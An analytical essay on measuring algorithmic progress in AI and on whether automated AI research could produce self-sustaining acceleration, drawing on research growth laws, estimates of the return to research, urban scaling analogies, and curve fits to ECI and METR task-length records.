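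Gundlach and colleagues first removed individual improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. The improvements included activation functions, ways of encoding word order, and optimisers (the rules that adjust a network's parameters). Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7-fold, so estimating total progress this way can overstate it considerably.

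Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers (which split text into tokens) brought the total to about 76-fold. The threefold-a-year estimate from 2024 implies 22,000-fold over the period from 2012 to 2023. To look for the missing factor of almost 300, Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. One was a modern transformer, another was a transformer with most of the post-2017 improvements removed, and the third was an LSTM. They assumed that no model could get its prediction error below 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

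error − 1.9 = a·C^(−p).

The exponent p was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Improvements to transformers since 2017 therefore hardly changed the slope, while the move from LSTMs to transformers raised it by about a third.

To see what that means for efficiency, we can ask how much compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer. Setting the two errors equal gives

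LSTM compute ∝ (transformer compute)^(0.093/0.067).

The exponent is about 1.39, so the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute grows as the 0.39th power of the transformer's compute. Increasing the transformer's compute tenfold makes the ratio about 2.4 times as large. In the experiments, the ratio was 7.9 at an error of 5.3 and 29 at an error of 4.4.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most additional compute into parameters. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that developers should increase parameters and data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much less efficient the older rule is, assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct. The gap first narrows as compute rises and then widens, reaching 3.7-fold at the level of compute they use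 for 2023. They did not check which rule developers had followed, so this figure is only a possible gain.

Extrapolating everything to that level, about 10²² FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352× |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6× |

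The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total corresponds to growth of about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the 2024 estimate. But at 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over the whole decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

Someone had to invent the transformer, and it was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest experiments. Compute growth explains only how that advantage grew to several hundredfold, so the 88% is not the share of algorithmic progress that compute growth caused.

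The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the line has to be extended by more than five orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 level. The total is 3,360-fold, but changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, can lower it to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold. The version of the paper that Epoch AI reviewed gave a total of over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, a somewhat higher compute level.

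The LSTM's low exponent could also partly reflect poor tuning, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each network type and found that a second LSTM layer made results worse, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. But they acknowledge that a more thorough search might narrow the gap. They point out that researchers long considered the optimiser SGD clearly inferior to Adam for training transformers, until a later study found settings that made SGD almost as good.

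These experiments show that a steeper line is a real possibility and that one large historical improvement probably produced one. They are weaker evidence about progress since 2023, because they don't cover reasoning models or test changes in training data. Epoch AI argues in its review that better data, including text generated by other models, may account for most of the recent gains. It also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is difficult to explain if algorithmic progress comes mainly from running the same few innovations at larger scale. However, this evidence is limited because developers have disclosed few training compute figures for models released since 2024.

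## What acceleration requires, and which part a slope can supply

An estimate of how fast algorithms have improved is not enough to predict whether the improvement will speed up. Growing research effort speeds up progress, while the exhaustion of easy ideas slows it down, and economists combine both effects in one growth law. A slope fitted across laboratories or models can supply some of the numbers needed to apply that law, but not how quickly ideas get harder to find.

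### The research growth law

The economist Charles Jones proposed the law in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies, and other researchers have since applied it to particular technologies. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, it is

dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β),

where θ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = θ·R^λ·A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.6, doubling effort raises the growth rate by only 52%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as algorithms improve. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 29% unless effort increases.

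Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

d(log g_A)/dt = λ·g_R − β·g_A,

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows steadily, the left side is zero, and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R.

The return to research, r, is a ratio of growth rates, like Huxley's exponent. It is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so if effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

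The ratio r = λ/β can be estimated from steady trends, but λ and β can't be estimated separately. A hypothetical field with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3 has the same r of 2 as one with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so the same steady growth in effort eventually produces the same steady growth in efficiency in both. An overnight doubling of effort would distinguish them, because the growth rate of efficiency would jump by 52% in the first field and by 100% in the second. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that the law has three unknown constants, so an analyst needs at least four dated values of A even if the law holds exactly.

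The equation for d(log g_A)/dt shows that the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, rises only while λ·g_R is larger than β·g_A. If effort grows at a constant rate, g_A therefore settles at r·g_R. Lasting acceleration requires the growth rate of effort to keep rising, which could happen if better AI systems do more of the research.

To include this feedback, let effort rise as A^f, where f is the percentage rise in research effort that comes from a 1% rise in efficiency. If nothing else adds to effort, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λf − β). It rises as A rises if λ·f exceeds β, or equivalently if

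r·f > 1.

In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research and a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips. Doubling how efficiently the systems run then doubles the number of AI researchers, so f is 1 and progress accelerates if r exceeds 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this case with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half for the second, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long,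 and in the model efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

In this case, r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ and β determine how sharply. Each doubling of efficiency would take 81% as long as the previous one in the invented field with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, and 71% as long in the one with λ = 1 and β = 0.5.

### Estimates of the return to research

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises how Erdil and colleagues used these estimates. They converted the gains into equivalent increases in computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. Their central estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

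For four other kinds of software, they had only an average growth rate of efficiency and counts of people publishing relevant papers. They started with a broad prior distribution for the parameters and updated it on a single data point. The table combines their results with Forethought's figures for the same fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
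| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not significantly above 1 |
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Two estimates from the same approach |

Epoch AI gives more weight to Stockfish than to the other software fields because the Stockfish data are much better. But chess engines are a poor proxy for language models, and the fields more similar to language models have very little data. The computer vision estimate is about training compute and the reinforcement learning estimate is about how much data a system needs, so neither directly measures how many AI researchers a given set of chips could run.

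Forethought defines r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In steady exponential growth, cumulative and current effort grow at the same rate, so both definitions give the same number. Forethought adjusts its estimates upwards for improvements that efficiency figures miss, such as new capabilities and better post-training, and its best guess is that r is about 1 to 4. It lowers this range to about 0.5 to 2 if the amount of hardware stops growing, because laboratories could then run fewer new experiments. These adjustments are based on judgement rather than measurement, and the lower range includes values that imply acceleration and values that imply slowdown.

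Much of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as effort. Erdil and colleagues note that an analyst of chess programs could count only the people working on the best engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrower group often grows much faster because it starts smaller. If efficiency and the narrow group both grew 40% a year while the broad group grew 10%, r would be 1 using the narrow group and 4 using the broad one.

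Statistical fit often can't determine which measure of research effort to use. Erdil and colleagues report that, in many cases, no measure fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). This doesn't show that research has no effect, because when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly, the data contain little information about how one responds to the other.

The ratio g_A/g_R can also mislead when growth isn't steady. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

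g_A/g_R = r − (1/(β·g_R))·d(log g_A)/dt.

If progress is already accelerating and effort is growing, the last term makes the measured ratio too low. Correcting the ratio requires β, which we can't get from the ratio alone. The simple method therefore works worst when progress is accelerating, which is also when a forecaster would most like to know r.

### From faster laboratories to faster progress

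It is tempting to estimate the effect of research effort by comparing laboratories. If those with more effort progress faster, it may seem to follow that progress will accelerate as effort grows. That argument needs several premises:

1. At a given date, laboratories with more research effort make more algorithmic progress.
2. Their greater effort causes the difference.
3. If all laboratories increased their effort, total progress would respond as the comparison suggests.
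4. Progress does not become harder quickly enough to cancel the effect of growing effort.
5. Effort will keep growing fast enough for the rate of progress to continue rising.

Comparing laboratories can establish that larger ones make more progress. Fixed differences between them, such as more talented staff, could explain part of the gap, as with cities. But even a perfect experiment at one date could not measure how quickly ideas get harder to find.

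To see why, assume that all laboratories draw on one pool of ideas, whose current level is A. Applying the growth law to laboratory i, its yearly contribution to the pool is

contribution_i = θ_i·R_i^λ·A^(1−β).

In logarithms, this becomes

log(contribution_i) = log θ_i + λ·log R_i + (1−β)·log A.

The last term is the same for every laboratory, so it only shifts the line up or down. If research quality θ_i is unrelated to effort, the slope across laboratories is λ. The exponent β is absorbed into the common intercept, along with everything else that affects all laboratories equally.

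With λ = 0.6, a laboratory with ten times the effort of another contributes four times as much. The slope would be 0.6 whether β was 0.3 or 1.2, but the two values lead to very different futures:

| | β = 0.3 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope across laboratories | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Return to research, r | 2 | 0.5 |
| Growth rate after A rises tenfold, same effort | 50% of its old value | 6% of its old value |
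| Effort needed to keep the old growth rate | 3.2 times as much | 100 times as much |
| Growth rate if effort also rises tenfold | 2 times its old value | 25% of its old value |

Following the laboratories for several years would help only if the analyst used the time trend, because the information about β lies in how the common intercept changes as the pool grows. Year effects separated size from shared trends in the city data, but here they would absorb the whole term (1−β)·log A in each year, and with it the information about β.

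Estimating λ is also harder than the formula suggests, because public data rarely show what each laboratory contributes to the pool. They show how good its models are. The slope then depends on whether the analyst measures a level or a rate, and on how ideas spread. Applying the growth law to three extreme cases gives these slopes against research effort, with both quantities in logarithms:

| How ideas spread | Slope of yearly discoveries | Slope of efficiency growth rates | Slope of efficiency levels |
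|---|---|---|---|
| Every idea spreads at once | λ | 0 | 0 |
| No idea spreads, and all laboratories start equal | λ | λ | 0 |
| No idea spreads, after long steady growth | r | 0 | r |

If ideas spread immediately, all laboratories have equally efficient algorithms, regardless of how much each contributed. When ideas don't spread and all laboratories start from the same level, the larger ones improve faster at first. But they also reach the harder problems sooner, which gradually offsets their greater effort. If effort grows at the same rate everywhere, all laboratories eventually improve at the same rate, and the larger ones stay ahead.

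In this last case, a snapshot of efficiency levels does recover r, but the assumptions are extreme. If r were 2, a laboratory with ten times a rival's effort would need only a hundredth of the compute to match the rival's performance. Real laboratories hire each other's staff and read each other's papers, so their efficiency probably differs less than it would in complete isolation.

A higher capability score is therefore not evidence of faster progress. In the earlier example of three invented laboratories, C was far ahead of A, but both improved equally fast.

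Competition and spillovers also make the effect of more effort different for one laboratory than for the whole field. Suppose laboratories race to find the same ideas, and each makes a share of the discoveries proportional to its effort. A laboratory with ten times the effort of another makes ten times as many discoveries, so the slope across laboratories is 1. But if every laboratory increases its effort tenfold, total discoveries might rise only fourfold, which corresponds to a λ of 0.6. Comparing laboratories overstates what the field would gain because part of one laboratory's success comes at its rivals' expense.

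Spillovers can have the opposite effect. If one laboratory's discoveries make researchers elsewhere more productive, a comparison between laboratories doesn't show that benefit, because the benefit raises everyone's results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that this could matter for acceleration. In its model, improvements amplify themselves if the extra research productivity they create outweighs the increasing difficulty of progress, a balance expressed as a ratio that must be above 1.

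Suppose two laboratories each have a feedback ratio of 0.6 from their own work, and feedback from the other adds 0.5. The combined ratio is 1.1, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Estimating each laboratory's own feedback separately would wrongly suggest that the field could not sustain one.

In Burtsev's basic model, more baseline research effort speeds up progress but doesn't change the ratio, because it speeds up the feedback and the exhaustion of ideas equally. Progress can therefore be rapid without amplification. Amplification can also begin so gradually that it looks like ordinary progress. Its speed is limited because improvements feed back only once developers have built the next system. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, an initial gain could grow at most 1.5-fold every six months.

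### An exponent from cities in a growth equation

The step from comparing units to predicting acceleration has a well-known precedent in urban research. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, used exponents fitted across cities in an equation for how a city grows. In their model, a city spends its output on maintaining its residents and adding new ones. If N is the population and b is the scaling exponent of output, then

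dN/dt = (Y₀·N^b − m·N)/q.

Here Y₀ sets the level of output, m is the output needed to maintain one resident, and q is the output needed to add one. If b is below 1, upkeep eventually uses up all the output and the population levels off. If b is exactly 1, the population grows exponentially, provided that output exceeds upkeep. If b is above 1 and output initially exceeds upkeep, the growth rate keeps rising and the population becomes infinite at a finite date.

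Bettencourt and colleagues, who did not expect cities to become infinitely large, concluded that continued growth would require major innovations at an ever faster pace to avoid stagnation or collapse. Even this conclusion depends on assuming that each city, as it grows, follows the exponent measured across cities.

Kirkley's later estimates for American metropolitan areas show how much this matters. For personal income, the exponent was 1.071 across cities and 1.013 within them. To compare their implications, ignore upkeep and let a city initially grow at 2% a year. The equation then gives an infinite population after

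1/((b − 1) × 0.02) years.

This is about 700 years with the cross-city exponent and 3,800 years with the within-city exponent. The uncertainty around 1.013 also includes values below 1, which produce no singularity. The central estimate for within-city GDP was 0.94, so the same equation would predict slowing growth. A small bias in an exponent can therefore cause a large error in a growth equation's predictions, although these times aren't serious forecasts.

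The equation also treats Y₀ as constant over time. We can't justify this from a snapshot, because Y₀ is the same for every city on the fitted line. *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* writes the constant as Y₀(t), which can change over time separately from the exponent. If Y₀ falls as cities grow, perhaps because good land becomes scarce, growth can slow even with an exponent above 1. In the research law, the corresponding assumption would be that β is zero, meaning that ideas never get harder to find.

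The inference from size to growth has nevertheless spread widely. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, a paper about the apparent absence of alien civilisations, cites the 2007 exponents and describes cities as systems "exhibiting unbounded growth".

### The threshold of 15% per capability point

Cunningham and colleagues take a different route to acceleration. They use the slope across models for only one of three factors and estimate the return to research separately. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in AI is

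r × E × K > 1.

E is the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability, and K is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. A 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by K percent, which raises research effort by E·K percent. So E·K is the f in the earlier condition r·f > 1. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure f, which is set to 1 in the simple case of fully automated research.

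To estimate the return to research, r, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They also assume that the number of researchers and the compute available for experiments each grow about threefold a year, so research effort triples however they weight the two. This gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1. They leave out the AI systems that laboratories now run to write research code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to such systems had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort is now growing faster. Cunningham and colleagues keep the threefold figure partly because their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024. Matching the periods makes sense, but it means that their r describes the recent past.

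Their value for K is 6.5, the elasticity that, as the previous section explained, they use for both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Because they define capability as C = e^ECI, its logarithm is simply the ECI score. With T for training compute,

elasticity of C = d(ln C)/d(ln T) = d(ECI)/d(ln T).

The 6.5 is therefore the slope from regressing ECI on the natural logarithm of compute across models. On average, ECI is 6.5 points higher for each 2.7-fold increase in compute.

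With r = 1 and K = 6.5, the condition becomes E > 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Since capability is on an exponential scale, each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from the older model to the newer one would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. (This 15 is unrelated to the 15 points per tenfold increase in compute.) The ECI's arbitrary unit doesn't affect the result, because if every score were twice as far apart, K would double and the required gain per point would halve.

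For the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At the time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

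ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because it relies on engineers' own impressions. It also measures how much faster people do their tasks, which is only part of research effort. Both suggest that the real average is below 9%. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 0.17, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, so their calculation does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

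Multiplying their three factors gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Reaching 1 with the same values of E and K would require an r of about 1.8. The Stockfish estimate and the central estimate for computer vision are both well below 1.8, but both of Forethought's ranges include it.

Feedback below the threshold can still make progress faster. Suppose human researchers and experimental compute contribute a growth rate g_X to research effort, while better algorithms add 0.56·g_A. With r = 1 and training compute held constant,

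g_A = g_X + 0.56·g_A, so g_A ≈ 2.3·g_X.

Algorithms would eventually improve at a steady rate, more than twice as fast as they would without feedback. Progress would accelerate only during the transition to that rate, so observing an acceleration is not enough to show that the loop can sustain itself.

### How the threshold depends on the compute slope

The conclusion that AI is still below the threshold at first seems sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The best guess in the Epoch AI review from the previous section was tenfold progress a year, for all stages of training combined. Using that figure instead of threefold raises r to ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls from 0.15 to 0.07, which is below the estimate of 0.087.

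But those numbers don't fit together. With K = 6.5, tenfold algorithmic progress and fivefold growth in training compute would raise the ECI by

6.5 × (ln 10 + ln 5) ≈ 25 points a year,

far more than the 15 points a year that Epoch AI observed at the frontier. An analyst who accepts tenfold progress should therefore use a lower compute slope, which raises the threshold again.

The previous section's accounting makes this correction automatic. Cunningham and colleagues don't carry out the following derivation, which combines their condition with that accounting. Let s be the yearly gain in ECI points, k the compute slope per natural-log unit and g_T the growth rate of training compute. In these terms, the accounting is

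k·g_A = s − k·g_T.

Since r is g_A/g_R and K is k, the threshold for E is

E* = g_R/(k·g_A) = g_R/(s − k·g_T).

The denominator is the number of points gained each year from better algorithms, so the threshold is the growth in research effort that has accompanied each point of algorithmic progress. For progress to sustain itself, each new point must raise research effort by at least that much.

A steeper compute slope now raises the threshold because compute accounts for more of the observed gain and algorithms for less, so research appears to have achieved less for the same growth in effort. If g_A instead comes from an independent estimate and stays fixed, a steeper slope lowers the threshold because each algorithmic improvement adds more capability. The table uses s = 15, fivefold yearly growth in compute and threefold yearly growth in research effort.

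| Compute slope, points per tenfold increase | Implied growth of efficiency per year | Threshold, efficiency growth inferred | Threshold, efficiency growth fixed at threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28× | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 3.6× | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 2.0× | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 1.1× | 1.08 | 0.12 |

The slopes of 7 and 12 are close to two of Ho and colleagues' estimates, the first from a regression that includes release dates and the second from a line through all models. The line through all models is probably too steep, so an analyst who infers efficiency growth from it would set the threshold too high and overestimate how far away self-sustaining acceleration is. An analyst who uses the same slope but fixes efficiency growth at threefold would make the opposite mistake.

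Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 0.15 is in the last column because it holds efficiency growth fixed. If efficiency growth is instead inferred from their slope and the observed gain of 15 points a year, the threshold is 0.24, or 0.18 if compute grew only fourfold a year. Their estimate of 0.087 is below all three thresholds. Under the table's assumptions, it would exceed the inferred threshold only if the compute slope were below about 3.3 points per tenfold increase. Their conclusion is therefore less sensitive to the slope than it first appears, although it still depends on the estimates of E and of research effort.

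Neither version is clearly right. The fixed version needs a measure of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on a fitted slope, and even the threefold estimate depends on one. The inferred version always agrees with the frontier's recent history, but any error in that history affects the result. For example, with a slope of 15, replacing 15 points a year with Epoch AI's newer figure of 14 raises the threshold from 0.24 to 0.31.

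## Measuring acceleration from dated frontier records

Analysts measure acceleration directly by fitting two curves to the record score at each date, one with a constant rate and one whose rate can change, and comparing how well they fit. Epoch AI and METR both found a speed-up around 2024 this way. Its size depends on the scale used for capability, how often developers release models, and sometimes a single model's score.

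### A bend in the capabilities index

The speed-up from 8 to 15 ECI points a year comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The analysis covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the records, then two lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 break dates, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The second line was 1.85 times as steep as the first.

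Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra parameters. One common measure is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, which is higher when the curve fits better. A lower BIC is better. The broken line has two extra parameters, the second slope and the date of the break, which cost 2 × ln 17, or 5.7. The better fit was worth about 9, so the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts this into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that someone who had considered both descriptions equally likely should now favour the break by 5.7 to 1.

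That is moderate evidence. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the broken line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. The 90% intervals run from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Searching so many dates also makes a chance break easier to find, and Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve as an alternative.

### Predicting scores that came later

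A flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers therefore fitted eight curves to the data up to a given date, predicted the scores of the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the exercise. The curves included a straight line, a line with a break, a quadratic and a hyperbola,

score = a + b/(t₀ − t),

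which becomes infinite at the date t₀. The researchers tested them on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming.

On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

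Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The choice of curve matters for forecasts because two straight lines imply a new constant pace, while a hyperbola implies a pace that rises without limit. The two-line fit also relies on hindsight, since a forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known to fit a separate line to reasoning models.

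Epoch AI repeated the fit with data up to 1 September 2026. The record rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models, and the reasoning line started almost 5 points above the other line in September 2024. This jump may help explain why the earlier analysis put the break five months before the first reasoning models came out. Its two lines had to meet, so it could only approximate the jump with a bend, which fits best if it begins before the jump.

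These data show little sign of a second bend. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But if we start with o1, which came out three months after o1-mini, the first rate drops to 11.5 and progress seems to have accelerated by 30%.

A new acceleration would also take time to show up. For 1 January 2027, Epoch AI's trend gives a record of 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. If the pace had doubled at the start of September 2026, the average new record would leave the interval after about six months. If it had risen by half, that would take about 15 months. (Both figures assume that the interval keeps widening at its current rate.)

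### Doubling times for task length

METR's task lengths provide a second record. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that task lengths at the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR reports them for both sets of tasks.

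| Period | Old tasks | New tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17× |

For models released before 2023, METR kept the old estimates. Growth looks faster when the starting date is later. But the three periods overlap, so their growth rates are not successive, and the last rate is based on the fewest models.

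The choice of tasks also mattered. The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, mostly because the new tasks changed the estimates for existing models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, to 31, but timed people on only five of them.

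In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its modelling, which lowered recent models' task lengths by up to 20% but has little effect on the trend. At an 89-day doubling time, task length doubles 8.2 times in two years. Lowering the final value by 20% removes a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days. Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results up to April 2026 gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, close to the January figures.

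The test is now the main obstacle to measuring acceleration. According to the website Globaia, the record reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026, and METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, its estimated limit depends heavily on the few it cannot do.

Estimates based on the latest record are especially fragile. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the jump in ECI score from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of task length in two months. That would raise task length from about 12 hours to 87, with a doubling time of three weeks. The calculation uses only two models, and METR's tasks are too short to check the result.

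### Training compute and hyperbolic growth

Faster growth in training compute might explain any acceleration in capability. Epoch AI's study of compute growth from 2010 to May 2024 compared a steady exponential with a hyperbola and with exponentials that have a break. Across all notable models, the results don't clearly favor either the steady exponential or the hyperbola. The hyperbola's BIC was 2.7 higher (worse), and it was preferred in 24% of the resampled datasets, but its error was very slightly lower on data left out of the fit.

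Among models in the top ten by compute at their release, the hyperbola fit worse in every resample. Adding a break improved the fit, but growth slowed after the break, to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. That figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3-fold a year. Compute growth therefore doesn't obviously explain the speed-up in capability, although the data end only weeks after the ECI break.

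### How a change of scale bends a trend

Whether progress accelerates depends partly on how we measure capability. Let y be a score, and let z = f(y) express the same capability on another scale. Then

d²z/dt² = f′(y)·d²y/dt² + f″(y)·(dy/dt)².

The left side is acceleration on the new scale. If y rises at a constant rate, the first term on the right is zero, but the second remains whenever f is curved. For example, if the logarithm of task length rises at a constant rate, task length in hours grows exponentially and so keeps accelerating. A linear change of scale has f″ = 0, so the 1.85-fold speed-up depends on the spacing of the ECI scores but not on the scale's arbitrary zero and unit.

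In an extreme case, we could measure each model's capability by the date the frontier first reached it. The frontier would then advance by exactly one year per year, no matter how fast AI improved.

Epoch AI's method gives different speed-ups for the two main measures: 90% in April 2024 for the ECI and 40% in October 2024 for the logarithm of task length. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* trusts the ECI more because it draws on more data, and more varied data. That reduces noise but doesn't show that ECI points are evenly spaced. It's also unclear whether the two speed-ups confirm each other. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that people design benchmarks around what current models can do, so both speed-ups could come from the same distortion.

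When two series of models pass through the same score at different speeds, the ratio of those speeds is the same on any scale, because rescaling multiplies both by the same f′(y). Reasoning and non-reasoning records could be compared this way, but their scores overlap by only about one point on the ECI scale.

The choice of scale also lies behind an argument that progress may soon level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 of METR's record-setting models:

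h = γ/(1 + e^(−δ(t − t₀))).

Here h is task length, γ is the level at which h flattens out, δ controls the steepness and t₀ is the inflection point, where h rises fastest. They found that t₀ was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

But Ge and colleagues measured errors in task length itself, while METR fitted its logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, missing GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds by five minutes counts the same as missing a 160-minute horizon by five minutes. On METR's scale, the first would be an error of more than a hundredfold. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the fits aren't directly comparable.

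Their curve also implies a ceiling, γ, which is twice the value of h at the inflection point. METR's estimates for record models released around June 2025 were between 90 and 110 minutes, so γ must be roughly 200 minutes. The data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which METR put at 289 minutes on the same tasks. The interval around that estimate was very wide, but the April 2026 figure of 17 hours is about five times the ceiling. Ge and colleagues presented the curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own.

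Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, and puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. They prove that a product of several S-curves, each starting later than the one before, can keep growing roughly exponentially until the final one flattens. A steady trend could therefore result from successive inventions, in which case it would continue only if another arrived before the gains from the latest one leveled off.

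Their measures of fit can't establish that this is what happened. A version of the model with exponentials in place of S-curves includes METR's simple exponential as a special case, yet its error is more than eight times that of the simple exponential. A more general model can't have a larger error when both are fitted to the same target, so the errors partly reflect differences in how they fitted the models.

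Algorithmic efficiency is a less arbitrary measure of acceleration. Suppose that reaching a certain score takes 10²⁵ FLOP in one year, 4 × 10²⁴ the next and 10²⁴ the year after (invented figures). Efficiency grows 2.5-fold over the first interval and fourfold over the second. Stretching or squeezing the score scale doesn't change these figures, because the same models still reach the chosen score. An analyst must still choose that score, but half as much compute means the same thing on any test. Efficiency is also the quantity in the research growth law. However, estimates of its growth are imprecise. The range in Epoch AI's review was 2-fold to 50-fold a year, so even a doubling of the growth rate could go unnoticed.

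### What the use of records adds

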